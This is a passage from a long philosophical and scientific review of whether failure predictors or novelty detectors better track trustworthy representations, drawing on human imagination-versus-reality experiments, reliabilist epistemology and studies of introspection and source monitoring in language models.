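The 20% figure may also understate what the network detects internally. *Latent Introspection* found that information about an injection appears in the middle layers and then weakens before the model produces its answer. It also cites a result in which removing a model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 date from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to the newest models.

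### Who supplied the word?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a memory test from human research. A model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The study tested six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families.

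When the question followed each pair directly, every model identified its own words 100% of the time. The word was still in the model's input, so the task hardly required a monitor. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 100% for Llama 3.3 to 48% for the smallest Gemma model when the steps were spread over several turns. Many errors began earlier, when the model failed to repeat the supplied word correctly.

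A second experiment put all the pairs first and the source questions afterwards, in conversations of 20 or 40 exchanges. Without feedback, the models were right about 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own. Much of that gap reflects a habit of answering "external". One Gemma model got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. To separate such habits from real discrimination, Ranjan and colleagues calculated

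*d*′ = *z*(share of own words called own) − *z*(share of supplied words called own)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that can't tell the two apart has a *d*′ of zero, whatever its habits. Most of the models were close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, at 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones.

When told after each answer whether it was right, the smallest Gemma model began to reverse its answers, with a *d*′ of −0.95 in the shorter conversations. With the same feedback, Llama 3.3 improved to a *d*′ of 2.3, but its confidence became misleading. It tended to be more confident in its wrong source judgements than in its right ones, so its confidence predicted failures with an AUROC of only 34%, where chance is 50%.

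The test resembles the older kind of reality monitoring, which concerns memories. Both words remain in the transcript, so a model could in principle answer by looking back at who wrote each one. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the model can judge the source of its current state.

### Looking for HOT-2 in a language model

One survey of published experiments used confidence to assess whether language models satisfy HOT-2, the indicator that comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory. A system that sorts reliable perceptual states from noise should be able to use the same machinery to judge when it is likely to be wrong. The survey found that models sometimes give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and that some models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. It found no experiment that combined the two by showing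 that a model's confidence comes from inspecting its own states. It concluded that language models have rudimentary versions of the ingredients, which is not enough to establish HOT-2.

The missing link matters because a model can estimate its chance of success without examining its internal state. It can learn which kinds of question are hard, much as a teacher can guess which exam questions a class will get wrong. The evidence from self-prediction is open to a similar doubt. Lindsey cites research which found that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, so a model could predict itself well through resemblance alone.

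It is also unclear what would count as perception in a language model, since there is no agreed line between perception and thought in such a system. Trivia, arithmetic and programming questions test memory and reasoning. Truth probes, entity features and the word-pair study all concern text (statements, names or entries in a transcript). Concept injection comes closer to what the theory describes, because the model has to judge activity present in the network at that moment, but researchers insert that activity, so it doesn't come from sensing anything.

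A model's failure to repeat a word in its context may be the closest equivalent to a misperception. In Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment, confidence was lower after such failures, as expected if the model monitors its perceptual reliability. In the second experiment, which used longer conversations, the failures had no detectable effect on confidence.

The survey's author proposed a more direct test, in which researchers would make a model better at some tasks and worse at others, without giving it any information about the change, and ask for its confidence before and after. If the new ratings matched the new performance better than the old ratings did, the model must have drawn on its own states. The change would have to be uneven, because a model that had become bad at everything could look well calibrated by always reporting low confidence.

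## Do human confidence and human reality judgements come apart?

Perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) is about human perception, and people can report both how sure they are and whether they think something was really there. *Confidence and metacognition* (Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues, 2024) defines confidence as a subjective estimate of how likely a decision is to be correct, which makes it the human counterpart of failure prediction. Deciding that something was seen rather than imagined is a source judgement.

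Confidence and reality judgements can clearly differ, since someone may be unsure which of two lines is longer but have no doubt that both are on the page. For the reverse case, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, give the example of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with failing sight have hallucinations but generally know that what they see isn't there. It is less obvious whether confidence drops when someone is wrong about whether they saw something or imagined it.

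### Perky's experiment

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to picture objects at a certain place on a wall, and secretly projected faint images of the same objects there. Nobody noticed the projections, and people took what they saw for their own imagination. Claude made a mistake in the same direction when concept injection led it to accept a planted word as its own.

The "Perky effect" now usually means a loss of sensitivity to faint stimuli when people picture something else, whereas Perky's own subjects made a mistake about source. Sydney Segal measured this loss in experiments that began in the 1960s. Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, reports that sensitivity (*d*′) fell from 2.74 to 1.70 when people formed visual images, while their willingness to say "yes" hardly changed. Distraction doesn't explain the loss well, because in later experiments the loss lasted four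 or five seconds after people had cleared the image away, and it disappeared if they imagined the picture behind the target instead of on top of it.

### The reality threshold

Perky's trick works only once per person, because anyone who learns that real pictures may appear starts looking for them. A modern online version with 272 people therefore gave each person only one critical trial, the tenth. Participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a striped pattern (a grating) tilted left or right, and rated its vividness from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Participants rated their imagery again, and only then learned that the grating might have been real and had to say whether it was.

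The experiment compared three models. In the first, people keep imagery and perception apart, so it makes no difference whether the gratings match. In the second, which follows Perky, the brain puts a matching signal down to imagination and discounts it. In the third, the two signals add up:

strength of experience = imagined signal + real signal

and people judge the grating real if the total exceeds a reality threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5. An imagined grating with a strength of 1.8 stays below it, and so does a real one with a strength of 1.0. Together they reach 2.8, and the person reports a real grating. An imagined grating with a strength of 2.7 would cross the threshold with nothing on the screen. The model keeps separate totals for the two tilts, so imagining a left-tilted grating adds nothing to a right-tilted one.

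The results fitted the third model. When the imagined and real gratings matched, 41% of people said the grating was real, compared with 25% when they didn't. Among people with matching gratings, those who judged the grating real rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't (3.12 compared with 2.16). Perky's model predicts the reverse, because people with vivid imagery should have attributed the real grating to their imagination.

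A second experiment tested whether people had mistakenly rated the vividness of the real grating rather than their imagery. It showed 339 people no grating, but 40 still reported one. Those 40 rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (2.80 versus 2.29).

The threshold can evidently change. After the critical trial, everyone practised telling real gratings apart and then answered the question again. In the second experiment 204 people changed their answers, and about 180 of them (89%) switched from "imagined" to "real", although the screen had shown only noise. They had just learned that faint gratings were common in this task. Expectations may also explain why Perky's subjects made the opposite mistake, since few people in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector.

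### Evidence or noise?

Reeves disputes the idea that imagery makes faint things more visible. In Reeves's model, imagery strengthens the signal but also adds noise that grows with it. If *S* is a person's *d*′ without imagery, then

*d*′ with imagery = *αS* / √(1 + *β*²*S*²)

where *α* is the boost to the signal and *β* the extra noise. For an experiment with 54 students, the best fit was *α* = 4 and *β* = 5. A student with a *d*′ of 0.2 would then improve to 0.57 by forming an image, and one with a *d*′ of 1.5 would drop to 0.79. The students' results did cross over in this way, at a *d*′ of about 0.7.

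Reeves also reanalysed an earlier experiment from the laboratory behind the threshold model, reading these rates of "yes" answers off a published graph:

| On the screen | No imagery | Same grating imagined | Perpendicular grating imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 4.2% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| Faint grating | 21.8% | 34.5% | 21.0% |
| Stronger grating | 55.5% | 62.2% | 50.4% |
| Strongest of the three | 85.7% | 89.1% | 78.2% |

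In five of the six comparisons, *d*′ was lower than with no imagery. That is a fair objection to the word "visible", but it doesn't refute the idea that imagined and perceived signals add together. An imagined grating that adds the same amount to every trial raises both correct and mistaken "yes" answers without changing *d*′. In the first row, people reported nearly twice as many gratings in pure noise, as a reality threshold predicts.

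The laboratories differ in their findings as well as their wording. Segal's subjects became, if anything, more reluctant to say "yes" during imagery. People who report very vivid imagery also show slightly smaller Perky effects, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which strength alone determines what seems real. Reeves uses "strength" to mean a mixture of vividness, plausibility and lack of control.

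Defenders of the threshold model have moved toward a similar view. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, describe the reality judgement as a graded inference from several cues, including sensory richness and top-down control. Neither cue is decisive. People also exert top-down control over real perception, for example when they pay attention. Researchers don't yet know how the brain weighs the cues.

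### A "reality signal" in the brain

In a 2025 brain-imaging study, a team led by Nadine Dijkstra looked for the total that the threshold model needs. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that people in a scanner imagined a left- or right-sloping pattern while looking for one in noise, and a pattern was present half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, rose both when people saw the pattern and when they imagined it. This activity also predicted whether they would call the pattern real, even when it was only imagined. The researchers call it a "reality signal" and propose that another region, the anterior insula, compares it with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no judgement of whether the pattern is real.

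The signal's name could mislead, because the signal tracks what people judge to be real, even when they are wrong. It is closer to a measure of the activity's total strength than to a record of where the activity came from. The evidence is correlational. Dijkstra plans to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real, but says this is technically very difficult.

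Lau, who developed PRM, co-wrote a commentary on the study, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025). It says the decision depends on fusiform signals that higher brain regions monitor, as PRM proposes, and its title distinguishes this monitoring from confidence. An earlier analysis of scans from 35 people found that the vividness of imagery and the visibility of real pictures affected some of the same frontal regions and the anterior insula. But a decoder trained on one classified the other correctly only 52% to 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

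### Confidence in an imagined grating

Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming asked whether people's confidence would reveal mistakes of this kind. Their first experiment included 102 people. Their second repeated it with 111 people and a better-adjusted difficulty level. On each trial, a grating either emerged from the noise over two seconds or didn't. People answered "present" or "absent", then rated their confidence on a slider from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain". In some blocks they imagined the grating they were looking for, in others the perpendicular one, and in others nothing.

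The analysis treats each trial as producing a strength, which a person compares with a cutoff called the decision criterion:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of gratings called present) + *z*(share of noise-only trials called present)]

A lower *c* means people are readier to say "present". Imagining the same grating lowered *c* from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second. Imagining the perpendicular grating didn't change *c* significantly compared with no imagery, although in the first experiment the difference between the two kinds of imagery wasn't quite significant either. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, had already found the same shift in three experiments and shown that it didn't depend on what people expected to see.

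Confidence has criteria of its own. People are confident in "present" when the strength is above an upper cutoff and confident in "absent" when it is below a lower one. To work out what insight would look like, the researchers simulated people with these values:

| | Says "present" above | Confident "absent" below | Confident "present" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagery | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Same grating imagined, no insight | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
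| Same grating imagined, full insight | 0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Zero is halfway between the average strength of noise and the average strength of a grating. Imagery adds 0.2 to the strength on every trial, which has the same effect as lowering the decision criterion by 0.2. Suppose the screen alone supplies a strength of 0.9. Without imagery, the person says "present" with low confidence. With imagery, the total is 1.1. Someone with no insight rates confidence on that total and becomes confident. Someone with full insight still says "present" but rates confidence on the 0.9 alone, and so stays unsure.

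The simulated people have a *d*′ of 2.5, so imagery raises their false reports of a grating from about 7% of noise-only trials to 11%. If we ignore the extra noise that the simulation adds to confidence, *confident* false reports rise from 1.2% to 2.0% without insight and stay at 1.2% with insight.

Participants' results resembled the simulation without insight. The researchers measured how much further the upper confidence cutoff lay from the decision criterion than the lower one did. This difference should be 0 without insight and, based on the values in the table, 0.4 with full insight. The estimates were −0.07 in the first experiment (95% interval −0.33 to 0.22) and −0.14 in the second (−0.44 to 0.15). People also answered "present" faster when imagining the same grating, and fast answers usually go with high confidence.

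This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The decision criterion in the second experiment moved by only 0.12, so full insight would have produced a difference of about 0.24, and the interval easily includes the difference that half as much insight would produce. For the comparisons of each cutoff's distance with and without imagery, the intervals extended roughly 0.3 on either side of zero, wide enough to include full insight. Ordinary tests on the ratings showed no significant pattern in the first experiment. In the second, confidence in "present" answers rose, as it should without insight, but confidence in "absent" answers didn't fall. The researchers call these tests inconclusive. We can say with some assurance only that nobody has found the drop in confidence that insight would produce.

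Relative to how well people detected the grating, their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well with and without imagery. A person's confidence can therefore predict failures reasonably well overall but still miss errors that come from mistaking imagination for perception.

### A special kind of question

If anything, confidence and reality judgements varied together in the experiment, and it doesn't show that they come from separate mechanisms. Saying "present" when there is only noise is both a wrong answer and a wrong judgement of source, so an ideal failure predictor would have detected it too.

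That overlap comes from the task. "Was there a grating on the screen?" is a question about source, so confidence in the answer is confidence about source. Near the threshold of vision, signal strength alone could determine both the judgement and the confidence in it. Miyoshi and colleagues accept that confidence and reality judgements may share a mechanism in visual detection if reality monitoring works by a strength threshold, but they expect a more complicated relationship elsewhere.

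An example from their review shows why. Suppose a person's visual system represents the direction of some moving dots as 15 degrees to one side of vertical, give or take 10. If the 10 degrees is one standard deviation, the person has about a 93% chance of being right about which side of vertical the dots are moving towards. The same representation makes it practically certain which side of horizontal they are on, so confidence changes with the question even though the representation and its source stay the same.

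### Insight afterwards

People did know something about their mistakes. At the end of the first experiment, 51 of them answered an open question about whether imagining the gratings had influenced what they saw. Twenty-four thought it had, 19 were unsure and eight thought it hadn't. In the second experiment, everyone rated the effect of imagery on a scale where 0 meant it had made them less likely to report a grating, 50 meant no effect and 100 meant more likely. The average was 68 for imagining the same grating, which matches the direction of the actual effect, and 47 for imagining the perpendicular one, which was not significantly different from 50.

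But people's estimates of how much imagery had affected them showed little correlation with how much it actually had (0.12), and did not correlate with their confidence on individual trials. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that, when looking back, people may have relied on abstract knowledge instead of what each trial was like. People could easily guess that picturing a grating makes them more likely to see one.

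They also cite an experiment on a visual illusion that separated the two levels more directly. In some blocks, people who had learned how the illusion worked reported what they saw, and in others they reported what they believed was on the screen. Only their reports of what they believed took the illusion into account, and in both cases their confidence followed the answer they had just given. The question about the grating could have referred to either what people saw or what they believed, so some of the apparent lack of insight may depend on how they understood it.

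### Unfamiliar and distorted pictures

Comparing confidence with novelty would require people to judge both on the same pictures. The closest experiments provide only part of this data. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, 145 people sorted photographs distorted with four levels of noise into 16 everyday classes, such as dogs, chairs and boats, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses the same ratings and reports that people classified the least distorted photographs better than the machines did, while most of the machines did better than people on the most distorted ones.

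These pictures looked strange, but every one belonged to a class on the list, so this is covariate shift with no new classes. Scrambling also makes a picture harder to recognise, so if confidence falls as the noise rises, people may be noticing that they are likely to be wrong rather than responding to novelty.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures how far a distorted picture departs from normal by how much human accuracy drops, relative to the usual variation in accuracy on undistorted pictures. The scale is useful for comparing machines with people, but a strange picture counts as normal if everyone recognises it. Because the scale defines strangeness by error, it can't show whether people distinguish strangeness from the risk of error.

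Miyoshi and colleagues' review includes indirect evidence on this question. Some neurons in the human parietal cortex fire according to how confident a person is in recognising a picture, whether or not the person has seen it before. In this memory experiment, at least, the brain represents confidence separately from familiarity, although "familiar" means only that the picture had appeared earlier.

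Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex can make people more confident, probably because it makes the sensory signal noisier while the cutoff for high confidence stays the same. If the cutoff is normally two standard deviations above the average signal, 2.3% of trials exceed it. If stimulation increases the standard deviation by half, 9.1% do. Diverting attention from a stimulus has a similar effect. Human confidence can thus rise under conditions it isn't adjusted for, much as a classifier may be most confident about inputs far from its training data.

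## Which test is closer to judging that a representation can be trusted?

A correct answer, a familiar input and a trustworthy representation can each occur without the other two. Five cases show this. In each, something in front of the system causes the representation, so imagery and hallucination are excluded. A representation counts as trustworthy here if it describes the scene accurately, and for a reason that would usually produce accurate descriptions of similar scenes.

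A cat-dog classifier mistakes a dog curled up in shadow for a cat because it extracts the features of a cat. It correctly labels a dog under an orange street lamp, although it trained only on daylight photographs. It labels an airplane as a cat or a dog. Another network receives a line drawing that fits "duck" and "rabbit" equally well. It trained on many such drawings and its features record the lines accurately, but it has to choose one label, and the dataset often lists the other as correct.

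In the last case, a network correctly identifies disease in a medical scan, but only because of a note in the margin. Grote, Genin and Sullivan call this shortcut learning in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The network reaches high accuracy by using a feature that correlates with the correct answer in some settings but not others.

| Case | Correct answer? | Familiar input? | Trustworthy representation? |
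|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in shadow, seen as a cat | No | Yes | No |
| Dog under a street lamp, seen as a dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| Airplane, seen as a cat or dog | No | No | Depends on the network |
| Drawing that fits "duck" and "rabbit" | Often no | Yes | Yes |
| Diseased scan, recognised by a note in the margin | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect failure predictor accepts the cases with correct answers, and a perfect novelty detector accepts the ones with familiar inputs. Failure prediction therefore matches the last column on both dogs, novelty detection matches it on the drawing, and neither matches it on the scan. This two-to-one count is weak evidence for failure prediction, because adding a second ambiguous drawing to the list would make it equal. The count also stretches the definition of failure prediction, which strictly covers only familiar inputs. The dog under the street lamp counts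 only if the test also covers unfamiliar inputs, as Guérin and colleagues' out-of-model-scope detection does.

Both tests reject the airplane, but whether they should depends on the network. A network that learned only to separate cats from dogs might represent an airplane by something like the length of its muzzle, and nobody should rely on that representation. A network with a thousand classes might represent the wings and engines accurately but have no label for airplanes. A person who sees an unfamiliar animal is in much the same position, and it would be odd to call that person's perception untrustworthy.

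### Failure prediction as a measure of trust

Whether an input counts as a failure depends on the network, which suits a measure of trust in representations because one network can represent a photograph well and another badly. In novelty detection, the same inputs count as novel for every network trained on the same data, even if one learned much better features.

Failure prediction also doesn't require defining which inputs are familiar, provided it counts every wrong answer as a failure. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that in data with as many dimensions as images have, even ordinary test photographs almost never fall inside the region that the training photographs enclose. Strictly, then, only the training photographs are certain to be familiar, and whoever builds a novelty test has to decide how different from them a photograph can be and still count as familiar. Comparing an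 answer with the truth requires no such decision when the truth is clear, but sometimes it isn't. For example, Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily over-brightened photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

One objection to failure prediction is that perception rarely involves a question with a right answer. Someone looking out of a train window represents thousands of things without naming most of them, and a failure predictor has nothing to predict until somebody picks a question.

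A monitor can learn how often a system goes wrong without ever receiving a correct answer, so the lack of correct answers is, by itself, a weaker objection than it seems. MetaGen, a monitor described in *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020), does this for a vision system by relying on the principle that objects don't come and go between views of the same scene. Suppose three views produce the outputs "cone, cylinder", "cone, cylinder, sphere" and "cone". The most likely explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, and that the system missed the cylinder once and hallucinated the sphere. Over many scenes, MetaGen estimates a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each kind of object, and uses these to infer what each scene contained.

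In simulations of 35,000 vision systems, MetaGen's average accuracy about the contents of a scene was 85.6%, compared with 80.3% for accepting whatever appeared in more than half the views. At the noise level where MetaGen helped most, the figures were 58.9% and 19.2%. But the simulated systems made their mistakes independently from one view to the next. If a system took the dog in shadow for a cat from every angle, MetaGen might not detect the error, because a consistent mistake looks just like a real object. The method also still requires a fact about what the scene contains, even if nobody knows it.

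I find it harder to answer the objection that a failure predictor assesses the final answer rather than the representation behind it. The answer can be worse than the representation, as with the drawing, or better, as with the scan.

Guérin and colleagues suggest that a misclassified input is probably badly represented too, meaning that its features don't resemble those of its class. They found that a monitor improved slightly when they built it without the misclassified training images, which indirectly supports the suggestion. The suggestion is plausible for the dog in shadow but not for the drawing, whose features resemble both classes.

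Ambiguity causes trouble of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* discusses someone who sees the vague silhouette of a horse. A confidence of 60% that there is a horse may be exactly what the view supports. But the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises it. This score is the squared difference between a person's confidence and the truth, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. For someone who is right 60% of the time when 60% confident, the average is

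0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Someone who is right 95% of the time when 95% confident averages about 0.05. Both people are as confident as they should be, and their averages differ only because of what they were looking at. Chow's rule likewise ranks the silhouette near the bottom. The low ranking is useful to anyone deciding whether to act on the answer "horse", but it doesn't imply a fault in the representation.

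### Novelty detection as a measure of trust

A novelty detector needs no right answers, because it compares inputs with other inputs. It could monitor a system that never names anything.

A better argument for it comes from the statistics of testing. Grote and colleagues explain how success on test data supports a guarantee about accuracy on future data. One standard form is Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* test inputs and a margin ε,

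P(test accuracy is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

With 10,000 test photographs, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. This guarantee holds only if nobody used the test data to choose the network and future inputs come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, the network may do as well as before or far worse, and the test result is no longer evidence for either. A novelty detector checks whether new inputs still come from the same distribution.

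Some philosophers hold a similar view about belief, called normality reliabilism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, what matters is how a way of forming beliefs performs in the normal conditions for its use. Jarrett Leplin's version requires that it never produce false beliefs in those conditions. No ordinary classifier could meet that requirement, so a version that tolerated a few mistakes would fit better. But conditions can be normal without being familiar. If every dog in the training photographs is standing on grass, a dog on a sofa is normal but unfamiliar to the network.

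Novelty detection is a flawed measure of trust because it accepts the dog in shadow, which makes a system less safe, and rejects the dog under the street lamp, which makes it less useful. Li and colleagues add that flagging changes such as odd lighting conflicts with how engineers design networks. A convolutional network's layout, for example, helps it recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. If a representation stays the same when the light changes, the design has succeeded, and a detector that flags the image is flagging that success as a problem.

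Novelty detection can also miss changes it is supposed to catch. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A patient with those symptoms may look just like the patients in a diagnostic network's training data, even though the symptoms are no longer good evidence of COVID-19. Comparing inputs can't reveal this change. The network's confidence probably wouldn't either, but checking its diagnoses against laboratory results would.

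### Reliable over which cases?

In epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, Goldman (1979) proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it was a mountain goat than someone who glimpsed it from a great distance, because distant glimpses are wrong more often. Goldman doesn't require the process to be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can still be false.

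By Goldman's standard, therefore, reliability depends on how a process performs over a range of cases, so knowing that one answer is right doesn't establish that the process behind it is reliable. The answer about the scan is correct, but the process that produced it would fail at a hospital where nobody writes in the margins.

It is hard to say which range of cases counts. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and these events belong to countless types. The types include seeing, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and even identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since the window pane is solid. Their success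 rates differ widely, so reliabilism does not settle whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type matters.

Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak" and set three conditions it must meet. It must choose the type by a general principle, not case by case. The success rates must fit plausible judgements about which beliefs are justified. And the choice must not bring in those judgements under another name, for example by sorting beliefs into ones with good evidence and ones without.

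*Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) explains that a type can be too narrow or too broad. If it contains only one case, its success rate is 100% or 0%, depending on whether the belief is true. If it is very broad, beliefs of obviously different quality get the same rating.

The two tests come close to these extremes. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 familiar photographs right. Of these photographs, 800 are well lit, and it gets 760 of them right. The other 200 are in shadow, and it gets 140 right. The table groups the photographs in three ways and gives the failure AUROC of a score that ranks the groups by success rate, with ties counting as half:

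| Grouping | Success rate in each group | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 90% | 50% |
| By lighting | 95% in good light, 70% in shadow | 72% |
| By whether the answer is right | 100% and 0% | 100% |

A perfect novelty detector treats all 1,000 photographs as familiar, so it gives a dog in full sun and a dog in shadow the same rating. A perfect failure predictor separates right answers from wrong ones, so "reliable" means only "right". Grouping by lighting is closer to what Goldman meant. It gives a lower rating to all 200 photographs taken in shadow, including the 140 that the network gets right.

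A failure predictor raises its AUROC by separating right cases from wrong ones more completely, so a predictor with an AUROC close to 100% measures truth more than reliability. Dutant and Olsson find a similar problem in a proposal by the philosopher James Beebe, which is, roughly, to choose the broadest type that no further factor divides into parts with different success rates. Lighting divides the photographs in this way, and so might the dog's pose or the colour of the carpet. Dutant and Olsson prove that the proposal either fails to pick a definite type or keeps dividing until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones.

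Real failure predictors are far from that point. MSP groups familiar inputs by the network's confidence. If the network is right about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of about 0.8, that 80% is the success rate of a type of process, and the network's own workings define the type. This satisfies Conee and Feldman's demand for a principle for choosing the type. The resulting ratings are plausible for most photographs but not for the scan. The network is confident about every diseased scan with a note and right about nearly all of them, so the shortcut lowers the rating only if the range also includes diseased scans without notes.

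Novelty detection can also use a better range. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images novel if the network's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the first step of brightening in their experiment would count as familiar and the next as novel. But this definition applies only to sets of images, not to single images. It also depends on how often the network is wrong, so a detector built on it would be doing a coarse kind of failure prediction.

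Some cases depend on facts that no monitor could find in the image. In a well-known example, Henry drives through an area full of convincing barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. His belief is true, his eyesight is good and the view is ordinary, yet some philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have been wrong. A classifier in Henry's car would pass both the failure prediction and novelty detection tests. Goldman counted only events inside the nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief, so on his view Henry is using the same process that works well elsewhere.

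Goldman has since replied that the generality problem arises for processes of every kind and needn't stop anyone from judging them. A spectator who watches a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots can tell that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to describe it. Likewise, an engineer can find that a monitor works well at one hospital without a general theory of which range of inputs to judge it on. But the spectator has seen the shots go in, and there is no such record for new inputs, which is where the choice of range matters most.

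### An answer, a test result or a representation

Failure prediction is the better test for a user deciding whether to act on a particular answer. The harm to the user depends on whether that answer is wrong, and a model can be wrong even when the input is familiar.

There is a moderate case for using novelty detection when a user wants to know whether a network's measured accuracy still applies. The guarantee that it does depends on the distribution staying the same. Comparing inputs checks only part of that condition, as the COVID-19 example shows, and a single odd photograph is weak evidence that the distribution has changed.

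Human perception may need both kinds of information. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, propose that the brain combines a momentary estimate of how noisy a representation is with a learned expectation of how noisy such representations usually are:

P(noise | estimate) ∝ P(estimate | noise) × P(noise)

Suppose a person judges the direction of a moving object at dusk. In the moment, they estimate their error at about 20 degrees, but from experience in daylight they expect 10. Combining the two gives a figure in between, so if the momentary estimate is accurate, the person is too confident. Noticing that the conditions are unusual would help, because the person could then give less weight to the daylight expectation. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite an experiment in which mistaken expectations about noise in central and peripheral vision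 could explain why people's certainty did not match their accuracy. The wider proposal is still largely untested.

Trusting a representation is different from trusting a classifier's answer, because the representation can serve many other purposes. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) defines the reliability of an input's representation using a collection of tasks. For each task, researchers fit the best final layer they can on top of the features. Reliability is the average performance of those layers on that input.

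Suppose the tasks for the dog in shadow are to tell whether there is an animal, whether it is indoors, what colour it is and what species it is. If only the species is wrong, the representation scores 75%. The representation of the duck-rabbit drawing would score well on questions about the drawing's lines, however the network labelled it. The representation of the scan might score badly on everything except the disease. These verdicts are better than either test's, but they depend on the list of tasks. This is the generality problem again, with a range of tasks in place of a range of inputs. For example, adding ten questions that depend on the species, all answered wrongly, would lower the dog's score to 21%.

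A monitor may also fail to use information that a representation contains. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) examined networks for skin-lesion images after training that substantially rearranged their features. Seven of eight reliability scores largely failed to track the change, although a probe trained on labelled examples could still recover the information they would have needed. The eighth, an energy score, showed an isolated trend that the paper treats only as a hypothesis. Other architectures might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to judge everything the features contain by a monitoring score.

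Failure prediction is still closer to judging that a representation can be trusted, because its score, unlike a perfect novelty detector's, can fall when a familiar scene is hard to see. The advantage is modest and depends on assuming that whether the network's answer is right indicates how much else the representation gets right. That assumption is reasonable when the network mistakes a dog for a cat, but not when the input is an ambiguous drawing or a scan with a note in the margin.

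## Does the divergence count against calling these detectors reality monitors?

In perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM), the reality monitor has a narrower job than judging whether signals can be trusted in general. It has to keep signals the brain generated itself from being mistaken for signals from the world. Among machine detectors, failure predictors may be the better candidates for this job, or novelty detectors may be. A reality monitor may also need both abilities, or neither may be enough, because the job is to tell where a signal came from. The last view has the strongest case, though that case depends on what information a monitor can access and on what gives a mechanism its function.

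### Confidence as a sign of a monitor

*Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs*, the survey that used confidence to look for HOT-2 in language models, comes closest to treating failure prediction as the test. Part of its evidence is that people with schizophrenia, who can have trouble telling imagination from reality, also tend to be worse at judging their own thinking.

Michel similarly suggests that, in the brain, confidence ratings may reuse some of the monitor's computations. If so, people should judge their accuracy badly on signals that never reach the monitor. This is true of people with blindsight, who can't bet accurately on their answers about objects in the blind part of their visual field. The suggestion also fits the finding that when visual neurons happen to be unusually excitable just before a stimulus, people report more things that aren't there and become more confident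 without becoming more accurate. A monitor that didn't adjust for the change in excitability would classify the extra noise as signal, which would explain both effects.

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) put this view into practice with small artificial agents that act on a grid. One kind of agent had a "Self-Model", a module that received no direct input from the grid but read a summary of the agent's memory, the agent's current state and the scores of the actions it was about to take. When Phua disabled the module, the agents did their task about as well as before, but their confidence no longer separated right choices from wrong ones. Phua calls this a synthetic version of blindsight and stresses that the agents are not conscious. The result partly follows from the design, because Phua routed the agents' confidence through the module. The agents also never had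 to distinguish signals they had produced themselves from signals that came from the grid.

The difficulty for this view is that a system can have useful confidence without a reality monitor, even if a brain that has one may get useful confidence from it. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026), which defends a rival theory, points out that artificial networks produce confidence estimates without any plausible higher-order experience. It adds that confidence signals in animals appear in parietal and orbitofrontal circuits rather than in the prefrontal regions that higher-order theories usually invoke.

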